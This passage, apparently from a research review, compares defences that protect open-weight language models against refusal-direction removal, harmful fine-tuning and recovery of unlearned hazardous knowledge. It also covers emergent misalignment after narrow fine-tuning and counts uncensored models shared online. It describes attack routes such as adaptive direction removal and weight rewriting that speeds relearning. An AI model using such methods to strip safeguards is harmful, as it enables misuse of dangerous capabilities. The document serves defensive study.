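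On Qwen2.5 7B, for example, AMRA had slightly lower average harm than INSEP (0.063 against 0.075) but a much lower composite score. Only 52.7% of AMRA's replies addressed the question, and it kept 84.8% of the original MMLU score, so its composite is $0.937\times0.527\times0.848=0.419$. INSEP kept the full MMLU score, and its weakest quality measure was 0.936, so its composite is $0.925\times0.936\times1$, or about 0.865.

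The table below gives averages over all models. The worst-case composite uses the most successful attack on each model instead of the average over attacks. The last column gives the lowest value of any of the three quality measures on any model.

| Defence | Mean composite | Worst-case composite | Mean harm | Lowest quality on any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 | 0.783 |
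| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 | 0.621 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 | 0.671 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 | 0.132 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 | 0.103 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 | 0.897 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 | 0.928 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 | 0.170 |

On six of the eight models, some other defence achieved a lower harm score than INSEP, each time by damaging the model. LAT reached a harm score of 0.003 on Llama 3.2 1B, but the resulting model refused about 87% of harmless requests. AMRA reached 0.007 on Gemma 2 2B, but only 17% of the replies addressed the question. ART often made Llama 3.2 1B evasive; when asked how to write a controversial blog headline, the model replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant.

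INSEP itself fails this way without the right loss terms. When Brugere and colleagues dropped the term that preserves harmless answers, average harm on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.056 to 0.031, but the composite score also fell, from 0.878 to 0.486, because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests and write incoherent text. Dropping the separability term instead reduced the composite score to 0.705.

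INSEP's lead is large, but its developers designed the benchmark and included an attack that one of INSEP's loss terms specifically trains against. Leaving that attack out makes little difference. INSEP then scores 0.789 and the next defence 0.540. Default settings may also favour some methods, so the developers trained about 100 versions each of INSEP and four rivals on Qwen2.5 7B. The best rival they report, a version of circuit breakers, reached 0.763, still below INSEP at its default settings. INSEP trails only on Mistral 7B, where circuit breakers had a slightly better worst-case composite, 0.581 against 0.559, even though the model's coherence had fallen to 0.621.

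### Later tests of ReFAT and AMRA

ReFAT did well in its developers' experiments but worse than no defence in the INSEP benchmark. Muhamed and colleagues also tested it. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after direction removal, except in the last two rows, which give average harm scores multiplied by 100.

| Tested by | Model | Undefended | With ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 10.4 |
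| Yu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 21.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 18.8 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 85.1 | 4.4 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9 | 0.0 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 66.5 | 7.4 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 90.7 | 8.4 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | GLM-4 9B | 87.0 | 52.9 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 86.3 | 57.6 |
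| Brugere and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 80.1 | 73.4 |
| Brugere and colleagues | Average of eight models | 45.5 | 64.3 |

The disagreement may come partly from retraining. Brugere and colleagues retrained every defence, whereas Muhamed and colleagues used a publicly released ReFAT model for Llama 3 8B. That model held up well against removal of the refusal direction, but it complied with only 60.4% of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary model. Where Muhamed and colleagues trained ReFAT themselves, the results ranged from excellent to poor.

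Settings alone don't seem to explain ReFAT's poor results in the INSEP benchmark. After the search on Qwen2.5 7B, the best ReFAT version Brugere and colleagues report had a composite score of 0.398, below the undefended model's 0.503 in the same comparison. A difference in training data or code could still be responsible. A developer who applies ReFAT to a new model can't assume it will match the published numbers.

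AMRA failed differently, keeping harm low on most models but often ruining their replies. Signs of this damage had already appeared in Truong's result on maths problems. Tuning matters much more for AMRA, and the search raised its composite score on Qwen2.5 7B from 0.416 to 0.743. Truong had also chosen settings separately for each model, so the benchmark's results with default settings probably understate what AMRA can do. The tuned version still declined about 16% of harmless requests and lost about a tenth of its MMLU score.

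LAT's results agree better with earlier work. Its average harm under plain direction removal was 0.436, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.455, as expected if LAT leaves refusal concentrated in a few directions. It did much better against some of the other attacks, so a benchmark with a single attack could have ranked it near the top or near the bottom, depending on the attack.

### Attackers outside the INSEP benchmark

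Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the INSEP benchmark, partly because it didn't distinguish the defences. In a side test on Llama 3.2 1B, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning gave a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. The other six defences scored between 0.705 and 0.790. None of the seven offered any real protection, which gives anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights reason to worry.

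INSEP also has not been tested against attackers who optimise a new direction on the defended model. The attackers in its tests did measure the defended model, but mostly with prompts from the same sources as INSEP's training data. A check with prompts from another source gave a low harm score of 0.033 on Llama 3.2 1B. A more thorough search on the same model raised worst-case harm to 0.328, still well below the undefended model's 0.795. Training INSEP against that search reduced worst-case harm to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps.

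Results for other defences suggest that adaptive attackers could do considerably better. On Llama 3 8B, Muhamed and colleagues found that circuit breakers, ReFAT and decoys each kept harmful answers below 5% against standard direction removal. When the attacker adapted to each defended model over several rounds, the highest rates of harmful answers were 75% for circuit breakers, 60% for ReFAT and 65% for a version of the decoys designed to resist repeated attacks. The 60% figure makes ReFAT look more robust than it was, because the attacked model's conversation quality had collapsed.

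## Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge and then retraining

Attackers who remove a model's refusals can extract only the knowledge the model contains. Some developers therefore also try to remove dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning, or to prevent the model from acquiring it.

Knowledge is harder to locate than refusal. Refusal varies mostly along a few directions, whereas knowledge of virology consists of many separate facts, and no single difference-in-means direction represents them all. LEACE could stop a linear probe from detecting whether a text is about virology, but the model might still correctly complete a sentence about a particular virus.

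Breaking refusal only changes when the model answers, whereas restoring removed knowledge requires the attacker to supply text that contains it. If the developer only hid the knowledge, a little retraining on almost any text may be enough to recover it. The amount of retraining needed is therefore evidence of whether a method removed the knowledge or hid it, but not proof, because recovery time also depends on how the weights are parameterized.

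### The WMDP-bio test

Most of these experiments use WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover facts that are close to dangerous work but fairly harmless themselves, such as which viral vectors carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A low score suggests that a model lacks the background for more dangerous work, but making a weapon would take much more than recalling facts, so a high score doesn't show that the model could help anyone do it.

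Models can also score well on the test without the knowledge it is meant to measure. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. On 405 of the questions, three language models all picked the right answer when shown only the options. One of the team's own models scored 73% on those questions and 43% on the other 868. The team therefore reports results on the 868 separately, and also uses a version of the test that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

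### What the unlearning methods change

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is the usual baseline. As Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, describe it, RMU steers representations of the unwanted subject toward a random vector and preserves the others. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2,$$

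where $h_\theta(x)$ is the representation at a chosen layer, $h_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the original model's representation, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants.

LEACE makes the average representations of hazardous and harmless text equal, whereas RMU gathers hazardous text around one point, where a linear probe could easily recognise it. RMU also reduces the differences within hazardous text. If the first term of RMU's loss reached zero, every hazardous token would have the same representation at that layer, and no probe of any kind could tell one pathogen from another there. That is stronger than linear guardedness, but Rosati and colleagues proved that even a constant representation can be quick to retrain.

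Circuit breakers use representation rerouting, which trains small added weight matrices at several layers to make representations of harmful text orthogonal to the original ones while keeping representations of benign text where they were. O'Brien and colleagues describe the aim as erasing all linearly encoded information about the harmful examples, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. For example, rotating the plane by 90 degrees, from $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(-x_2,x_1)$, makes every vector orthogonal to its original, but a newly trained linear probe works as well as before.

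Representation noising (RepNoise), proposed by Rosati and colleagues in 2024, trains a model so that its representations of harmful text have the same distribution as random noise. It measures the difference between the two distributions with kernels, as HSIC does, so it is the closest of these methods to nonlinear erasure. But the representations can match noise as a group while each one still identifies its source text, so even a perfect match would not imply that the representations are independent of the text.

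Erasure of language memory (ELM) mainly targets the model's output. Training shifts the model's predictions on a hazardous subject toward what the original model would write as a novice rather than an expert. This objective doesn't require the model's representations to lose the concept.

TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates retraining attacks on copies of the model and updates the original so that the attacked copies perform badly. It does for knowledge roughly what ART does for refusal. Casper and colleagues also list it among methods that add noise to a model's internal activations. TAR is the only one of these five methods that trains against retraining attacks, but O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it takes a lot of compute and is hard to run reliably.

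### How quickly the knowledge comes back

In their February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B after each of these treatments, using five learning rates with three runs at each. They counted the steps until accuracy on WMDP-bio passed 60% or the model broke down. The table gives ranges of averages across the four higher learning rates, then the result at the lowest.

| Treatment | Starting accuracy | Steps, four higher rates | Accuracy reached | Lowest rate |
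|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 23–40 | 62.5–65.1% | 55.8% after 510 steps |
| Circuit breakers | 25.1% | 23–33 | 60.9–64.3% | 59.5% after 300 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30–40 | 61.6–65.0% | 46.8% after 510 steps |
| ELM | 20.4% | 20–33 | 62.1–67.1% | 60.7% after 120 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66–126 | 60.9–63.8% | 30.7% after 510 steps |
| None | 48.2% | 10–30 | 60.9–65.1% | 60.7% after 93 steps |

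RMU appears to work very well before retraining, with accuracy close to guessing. At four of the five learning rates, 40 or fewer steps of retraining raised accuracy to about 63%. TAR resisted retraining longest. A developer who tested only the lowest learning rate would have thought it almost unbreakable, but an attacker can choose a higher rate.

The untouched model also needed training to pass 60%, perhaps only to learn the test's format, so not all of this retraining restored lost knowledge. At each of the four higher rates, the RMU model needed only 10 to 13 more steps than the untouched model, while the TAR model needed three to seven times as many steps as the untouched model. The accuracies can't be compared between papers. O'Brien and colleagues measured 72.4% for the chat version of this model on the full test, so the two groups probably scored it differently.

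O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected by circuit breakers on ordinary Wikipedia text instead of papers about pathogens, and the protection quickly stopped working. The model is unlikely to have relearned the answers from such general text, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

### Claimed resistance and outside tests

According to Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce defences often report models that withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most for these training methods. Part of the gap may arise because one step usually trains on several examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

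Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to make such tests comparable. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences, and searched for the most damaging settings for each combination of attack and model. They measured refusal rather than knowledge, scoring from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Without that rule, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored highest for harmfulness had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro and would have been of little use.

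All 21 models had worst-case harm scores above 0.74. The version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had protected with TAR had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

A second experiment helps explain why developers and outsiders disagree. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a deliberately weak attack that was short and used little harmful data. Against the weak attack, Booster cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack of the same kind, neither defence kept the score below 0.82 on any of three models. Both results are correct, but a paper that reported only the first would mislead readers about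 how safe the weights are to publish.

These tests concern refusal, so they don't show that removed knowledge would return as easily. The main exception to the pattern of quick recovery is keeping the knowledge out of the model's training data.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of the same design from scratch, removing different material from each model's data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Another language model produced a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology. The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, removing 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a final phase with more scientific text. In that final phase, the weaker filter passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them.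 Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. On one set of labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even so, scores on general tests hardly changed.

On the 868 WMDP-bio questions without obvious shortcuts, the stronger filter lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 34.7%. When the filtered models could not see the answer options, they scored about the same as random guessing. Circuit breakers produced slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice version, so filtering had no clear advantage before retraining.

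The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subjects, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text changed the biology scores of the models with circuit breakers but not those of the filtered models. This is what one would expect if the filtered models lacked the knowledge and circuit breakers had only suppressed it.

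Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle for someone with the right data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the data may be the main bottleneck, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Larger models would also cost more to retrain, and Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

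Filtering seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. It resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered version, and it complied more often with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. They suggest that a model needs precise information to answer a question about virology, but not to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. If so, filtering can't replace protecting refusal. Results for knowledge are also mixed. Casper and colleagues mention an ineffective attempt at filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and evidence that the effects of filtering narrow scientific topics don't last.

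O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the training data. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the altered papers often raised the models' test scores. The papers may have made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the test.

### The October 2026 reanalysis

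In their October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues challenged the claim that filtering makes a model harder to retrain. They retrained the released unfiltered model and the one with the stronger filter on 1,173 of the WMDP-bio questions, keeping 100 for testing. In some runs they first rewrote the attention weights without changing any outputs. The results below are averages over three runs of 293 updates.

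| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After the rewriting, the filtered model scored 69.3% on the training questions, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. The opposite rewriting made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the data that the filter removes. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in 2025 is an artefact of how the weights happen to be written, and that filtering itself may add little or no resistance.

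Their objection to the method is sound. The rewriting needs no data or training, so an attacker could do it with almost no effort. A developer could also rewrite an unfiltered model to make it look resistant. Slow recovery is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seemed in 2025.

The evidence that filtering adds nothing is much weaker, because a model can score well on training questions by memorising answers it has just seen. On the held-out questions, the filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one after rewriting, which had closed about 60% of the original gap. With 100 test questions and three runs, the remaining gap could be noise or a lasting effect of the filter.

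The comparison is also uneven, because only the filtered model received the rewriting that speeds up learning. An attacker could try the same rewriting on the unfiltered model, and if it worked there too, the gap might reopen. A guarantee has to hold for the version of a model that learns fastest, so the fastest filtered model should be compared with the fastest unfiltered one.

Another difficulty is that the two experiments used different training material. The 2025 team retrained on papers for thousands of steps, and the 2026 team on test questions for a few hundred. A model trained on questions learns the format and the shortcuts along with the facts, and the full set includes the 405 questions that models can answer from the options alone. Since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, a model could get much of the way to 54% without learning any biology. In the February tests,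 the filtered model had already improved quickly at the highest learning rate, from 40.8% to 61.8% in 126 steps, but at the next highest it had reached only 47.6% after 510.

Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training, and say that filtering can still be useful. Nobody seems to have repeated the long retraining on papers using models whose weights were rewritten. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that filtering removes knowledge that circuit breakers leave in place, and to doubt that the 10,000-step figure applies to a well-prepared attacker.

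### Proteins and medicine

Protein models learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Researchers can test the effects of data filtering on them without multiple-choice questions, by comparing the models' predictions with laboratory measurements. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124, and performance on other proteins stayed about the same.

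Retraining on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery took between $47 and $79 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, which is mildly encouraging for developers, but $79 would not stop anyone who had the sequences.

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make filtering more durable. At regular intervals during pretraining, their method, DETER, trains the model to do worse on some of the documents that the filter removed. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and counted how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model level with an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion parameters, the results were:

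| Method | Medical text needed (million tokens) | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual words and word pieces | 0.23 | 2.2 times |
| DETER | 2.09 | 20 times |

RMU again added very little. DETER's advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, to twentyfold in the largest, with a small loss in general performance. This suggests that timing matters, and that a model trained under constant suppression may give an attacker less to build on than one that a developer edits at the end of training.

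The absolute amounts are small, however. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. By the end of a longer attack, DETER had lost its advantage over word-level filtering on medical questions, though it remained ahead of document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi chose the best learning rate and schedule for the attacker in each case, which reduces the risk of underestimating the attack because of poor tuning. Suppression may also have left the weights in a form that is slow to retrain, and a rewriting like the one in the October paper might partly undo that.

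### Knowledge from prompts and searches

Models trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Models with circuit breakers largely failed even when the prompt contained the answer, presumably because circuit breakers disrupt the processing of hazardous text regardless of its source.

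The two methods therefore cover different weaknesses, and a model with both resisted several attacks better than a model with either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract in the prompt, because fine-tuning disabled the circuit breakers and the abstract provided the information the filter had kept out.

It isn't clear how much an attacker gains by giving the model a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can do this can also use the tool directly, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts find better answers on the web than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that knows no virology would remain at a disadvantage even with a search engine, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

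A filtered model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage for a company that keeps the model's weights private. The company could connect the model to a database of sensitive research for vetted scientists and withhold the database from everyone else. Once the weights are public, anyone can connect the model to whatever documents they have.

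## Evidence on use: what developers and attackers gain from the same tools

Researchers have also used erasure and direction removal to improve models. Here the developer chooses the edit and wants to keep it, so the edit may be worth making even if an attacker could undo it in minutes.

### Fewer refusals of harmless requests

Models sometimes refuse a harmless request because it sounds harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) reduced such false refusals in five chat models by deleting a single direction.

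A developer who wants a model to stop refusing alarming but harmless requests might first try deleting the difference in mean activations between those requests and ordinary ones. When Wang and colleagues deleted this direction from Llama 2 7B, the model answered every alarming but harmless request in one test, but it also answered 46.1% of harmful requests, up from 2.3%. The deleted direction overlapped with the one for refusing harmful requests, so they subtracted the overlap and deleted only the remainder. The model then answered 65.6% of the alarming but harmless requests, up from 14.8% before any deletion, and 3.1% of the harmful ones.

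Deleting the direction for alarming but harmless requests can also make a model answer harmful ones if the two directions overlap. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two numbers in its representation add up to more than 4. Ordinary requests sit at (0, 0), harmful ones at (5, 0) and alarming but harmless ones at (2, 3), so it refuses the last two. Deleting the direction of (2, 3) moves the harmful requests to (3.46, −2.31). These numbers add up to 1.15, so the model now answers harmful requests. Subtracting the overlap with (5, 0) first turns (2, 3) into (0, 3). Deleting that direction instead leaves the harmful requests at (5, 0), so the model still refuses them. The alarming requests move to (2, 0), so the model answers them.

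The main results, as percentages before and after the edit, were:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Alarming but harmless requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.0 → 5.0 | 60.9 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 → 6.0 | 27.3 → 47.6 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.0 → 5.0 | 14.8 → 65.6 | 47.6 → 47.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.0 → 4.0 | 5.5 → 26.7 | 53.6 → 53.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.0 → 5.0 | 4.7 → 30.5 | 63.8 → 63.4 |

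The harmful set has only 100 requests, so a rise of two points means two more requests answered. On a second set of 128, the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, a small absolute change that more than triples the failures. The edit adds no computation when the model runs, and a developer can subtract less of the overlap to make the model less cautious about ambiguous requests. However, these models are old, and none reasons before answering.

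### Keeping a concept out of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour well beyond that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that its answers to unrelated questions expressed a willingness to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In the same year, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) as a remedy. The developer finds directions that represent unwanted concepts and deletes them from the model's representations during fine-tuning, so that training can't lower the loss by relying on them. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the deletion.

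Suppose the harmfulness of a reply is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 only for coding requests and $x_2$ is 1 for every request. Both weights start at zero. Fine-tuning on harmful code, with a target of 1, raises both weights equally until each is 0.5, so replies to all other requests then have a harmfulness of 0.5. If the developer deletes $x_2$ during training, $w_1$ rises to 1 and $w_2$ stays at zero, so the model learns the coding task and its other replies don't change.

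*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. But CAFT requires finding and interpreting the directions separately for each model, and nobody had tested it across a wide range of sizes. The limited range matters because Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

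They also tested a much simpler remedy, stopping training earlier. Seven of their training runs produced emergent misalignment. In five of those, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. They acknowledge that CAFT offers a better trade-off between task performance and misalignment on the models tested so far, but early stopping requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

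*BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behaviour and discourages fine-tuning from strengthening them. Across six kinds of fine-tuning data, this cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% without reducing performance on the intended task. But when training went on for long enough, the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers. This happened in ordinary training, without an attacker, because the blocked behaviour still helped to lower the loss.

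Editing representations isn't always the best option. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five safeguards for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, including steering the model along an "evil" direction during training. The best overall results came from mixing general training examples into the customer's data, chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them.

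### Concept concentration

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, tried to make harmfulness easier to erase. Their method, concept concentration (COCA), changes the training data so that the model learns to reason about a request before refusing it, naming the unsafe concepts in it and checking whether any are present. GPT-4o wrote this reasoning for 10,000 illegal requests, which the researchers mixed with 60,000 helpful examples. The training is meant to concentrate harmfulness in a linear subspace so that a linear edit can erase it.

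The theory behind this is weak. Yang and colleagues present a theorem that if a representation carries any information about a concept, the least distorting edit that makes it independent of the concept replaces every input with the same constant. In the earlier example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent normal numbers and the concept is the sign of $x_1x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to zero makes the result independent of the concept at an average squared distortion of 1, while replacing both numbers with their averages has a distortion of 2. So the theorem is false as stated, and nonlinear erasure doesn't have to destroy all the information in a representation.

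A second result, meant to show that COCA's training concentrates harmfulness along one direction, concerns the covariance between the representation and a yes-or-no label. That covariance is a single vector however the model is trained, so the result does not limit what a nonlinear probe could find.

Yang and colleagues tested two methods of making small edits to a model's internals. LoFiT adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads, and ReFT learns a change to the representations themselves. They trained each method once with ordinary refusals and once with COCA's annotated data, then measured how often six kinds of jailbreak succeeded.

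| Method | Jailbreak success, Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak success, Qwen2.5 7B | Maths and coding score, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT, ordinary refusals | 44.9% | 40.0% | 43.6% |
| LoFiT, COCA data | 10.4% | 16.9% | 44.3% |
| LoFiT, other reasoning data | 17.1% | 18.6% | not reported |
| ReFT, ordinary refusals | 44.3% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| ReFT, COCA data | 22.4% | 20.6% | 43.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 7.8% | 6.6% | 44.1% |
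| Affine editing | 9.3% | 8.8% | 7.3% |

Training on COCA's data made the models much harder to jailbreak while preserving their maths and coding scores. It also lowered Qwen's rate of refusing safe prompts from 32.8% to 21.2%. Most of the gain seems to come from teaching the model to reason before it answers, since a different set of reasoning data did nearly as well on Qwen. Naming specific concepts probably helps too. Replacing them with one generic phrase made all six kinds of jailbreak succeed more often, two of them by over 30 percentage points.

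Circuit breakers resisted jailbreaks better and scored similarly on maths and coding, though Yang and colleagues object that they produce incoherent refusals. The affine edit, which is the closest in the table to the formulas in earlier sections, ruined the model. The experiments don't include LEACE or test whether a closed-form eraser works better after COCA's training. They show that reasoning data improves two learned edits, which is useful but falls well short of erasing harmfulness.

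Unlike defences against direction removal, COCA tries to separate harmful and harmless requests more cleanly. INSEP, for example, makes them overlap along the direction that an attacker would measure. Cleaner separation may help a company whose users can only write prompts, but in an open-weight model it might give an attacker a better target. Yang and colleagues tested only jailbreak prompts, so the risk to open-weight models remains a guess.

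### Why these uses ask less of an edit

The false-refusal edit and CAFT don't face attackers. A user who wants help with a Python process has no reason to restore the model's refusal, and a company that fine-tunes a model for its own work doesn't want it to become malicious. COCA does face attackers, but they can't change the model's weights.

Average performance is a reasonable measure of success when no one is trying to make the model misbehave. If an edit cuts the rate of bad replies from 20% to 2%, ordinary users will see a tenth as many. But someone looking for a bad reply can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of producing one, 35 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one bad reply.

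The developer also doesn't need to hide the concept from every possible probe. The false-refusal edit works if the model answers the questions it should, even if a new probe could still pick out the alarming ones. A developer who controls the model can also withdraw an edit that turns out badly.

### Counting modified models

Attackers' use of these tools is harder to study because anyone can run a downloaded model in private. The best evidence comes from sites where people share models.

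In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) counted 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models, from 1,303 accounts, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of 9 September 2025. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "unsafe" and "roleplay", then filtered out other kinds of model. Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of these repositories, though it had no figures for about a tenth of them. For comparison, the site held over two million models in all, and one ordinary chat model alone had 38.4 million downloads.

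Sokhansanj's count of 8,608 repositories includes every match for a search, even ambiguous cases such as models made for role-play, which may still refuse dangerous requests. Many of the repositories are compressed copies of the same model, and one account hosted 18.5% of the total. The count also doesn't measure how often people use direction removal, because it includes models made by fine-tuning or by merging a modified model with others, and the study doesn't give a count for each method.

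Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, they complied at least partly with 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. This is good evidence that many of the modified models work as labelled. But the selection favoured large, recent models from each family that appeared to be modified, so the 80% may not hold for the other repositories. The prompts also covered matters such as election disinformation and content that Chinese law restricts, and a model could comply without giving an accurate or useful answer. Sokhansanj published a two-page annotation to the paper in January 2026, which is worth checking before relying on the exact figures.

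Download counts are an even worse measure of harm. Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of distinct users, and one person may download the same model many times, such as whenever they rent a new machine. But one person can download a model once and share copies with many others. The counts also don't show whether someone wanted a phishing email, a violent novel or a model that didn't lecture them.

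10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a newer count, which covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and separates originals from copies. Keyword searches and crawls of known accounts found 17,727 candidates. A language model sorted them and rejected about 30% as false positives, which suggests that a count based mainly on keywords could be quite inaccurate. Of the remaining 12,360 repositories, 3,471 were original modified models and 8,164 were compressed copies. The rest were merged models and datasets.

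Until late 2025, people needed a working knowledge of a model's internals to remove its safeguards. New software then reduced the work to a single command. 10a Labs also found that the number of new original models rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before the software appeared to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people or groups producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

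More modified models don't necessarily mean more use. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to such a model. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, but the increase began before the new software appeared and followed the spread of easy ways to install models. One family of modified models, readily available in a popular catalogue, accounted for 30% of the projects. If people mostly use whatever is easiest to install, another thousand modified models may not increase use much.

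10a Labs classed 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or making malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A malicious project may never have had a victim, and criminals may not publish their best work. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of modified models in cybercrime, describes malicious use as increasing and the difficulty of finding the models as the biggest barrier to studying it. In July 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating this as evidence of safety, since the models were improving quickly.

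### What developers report before release

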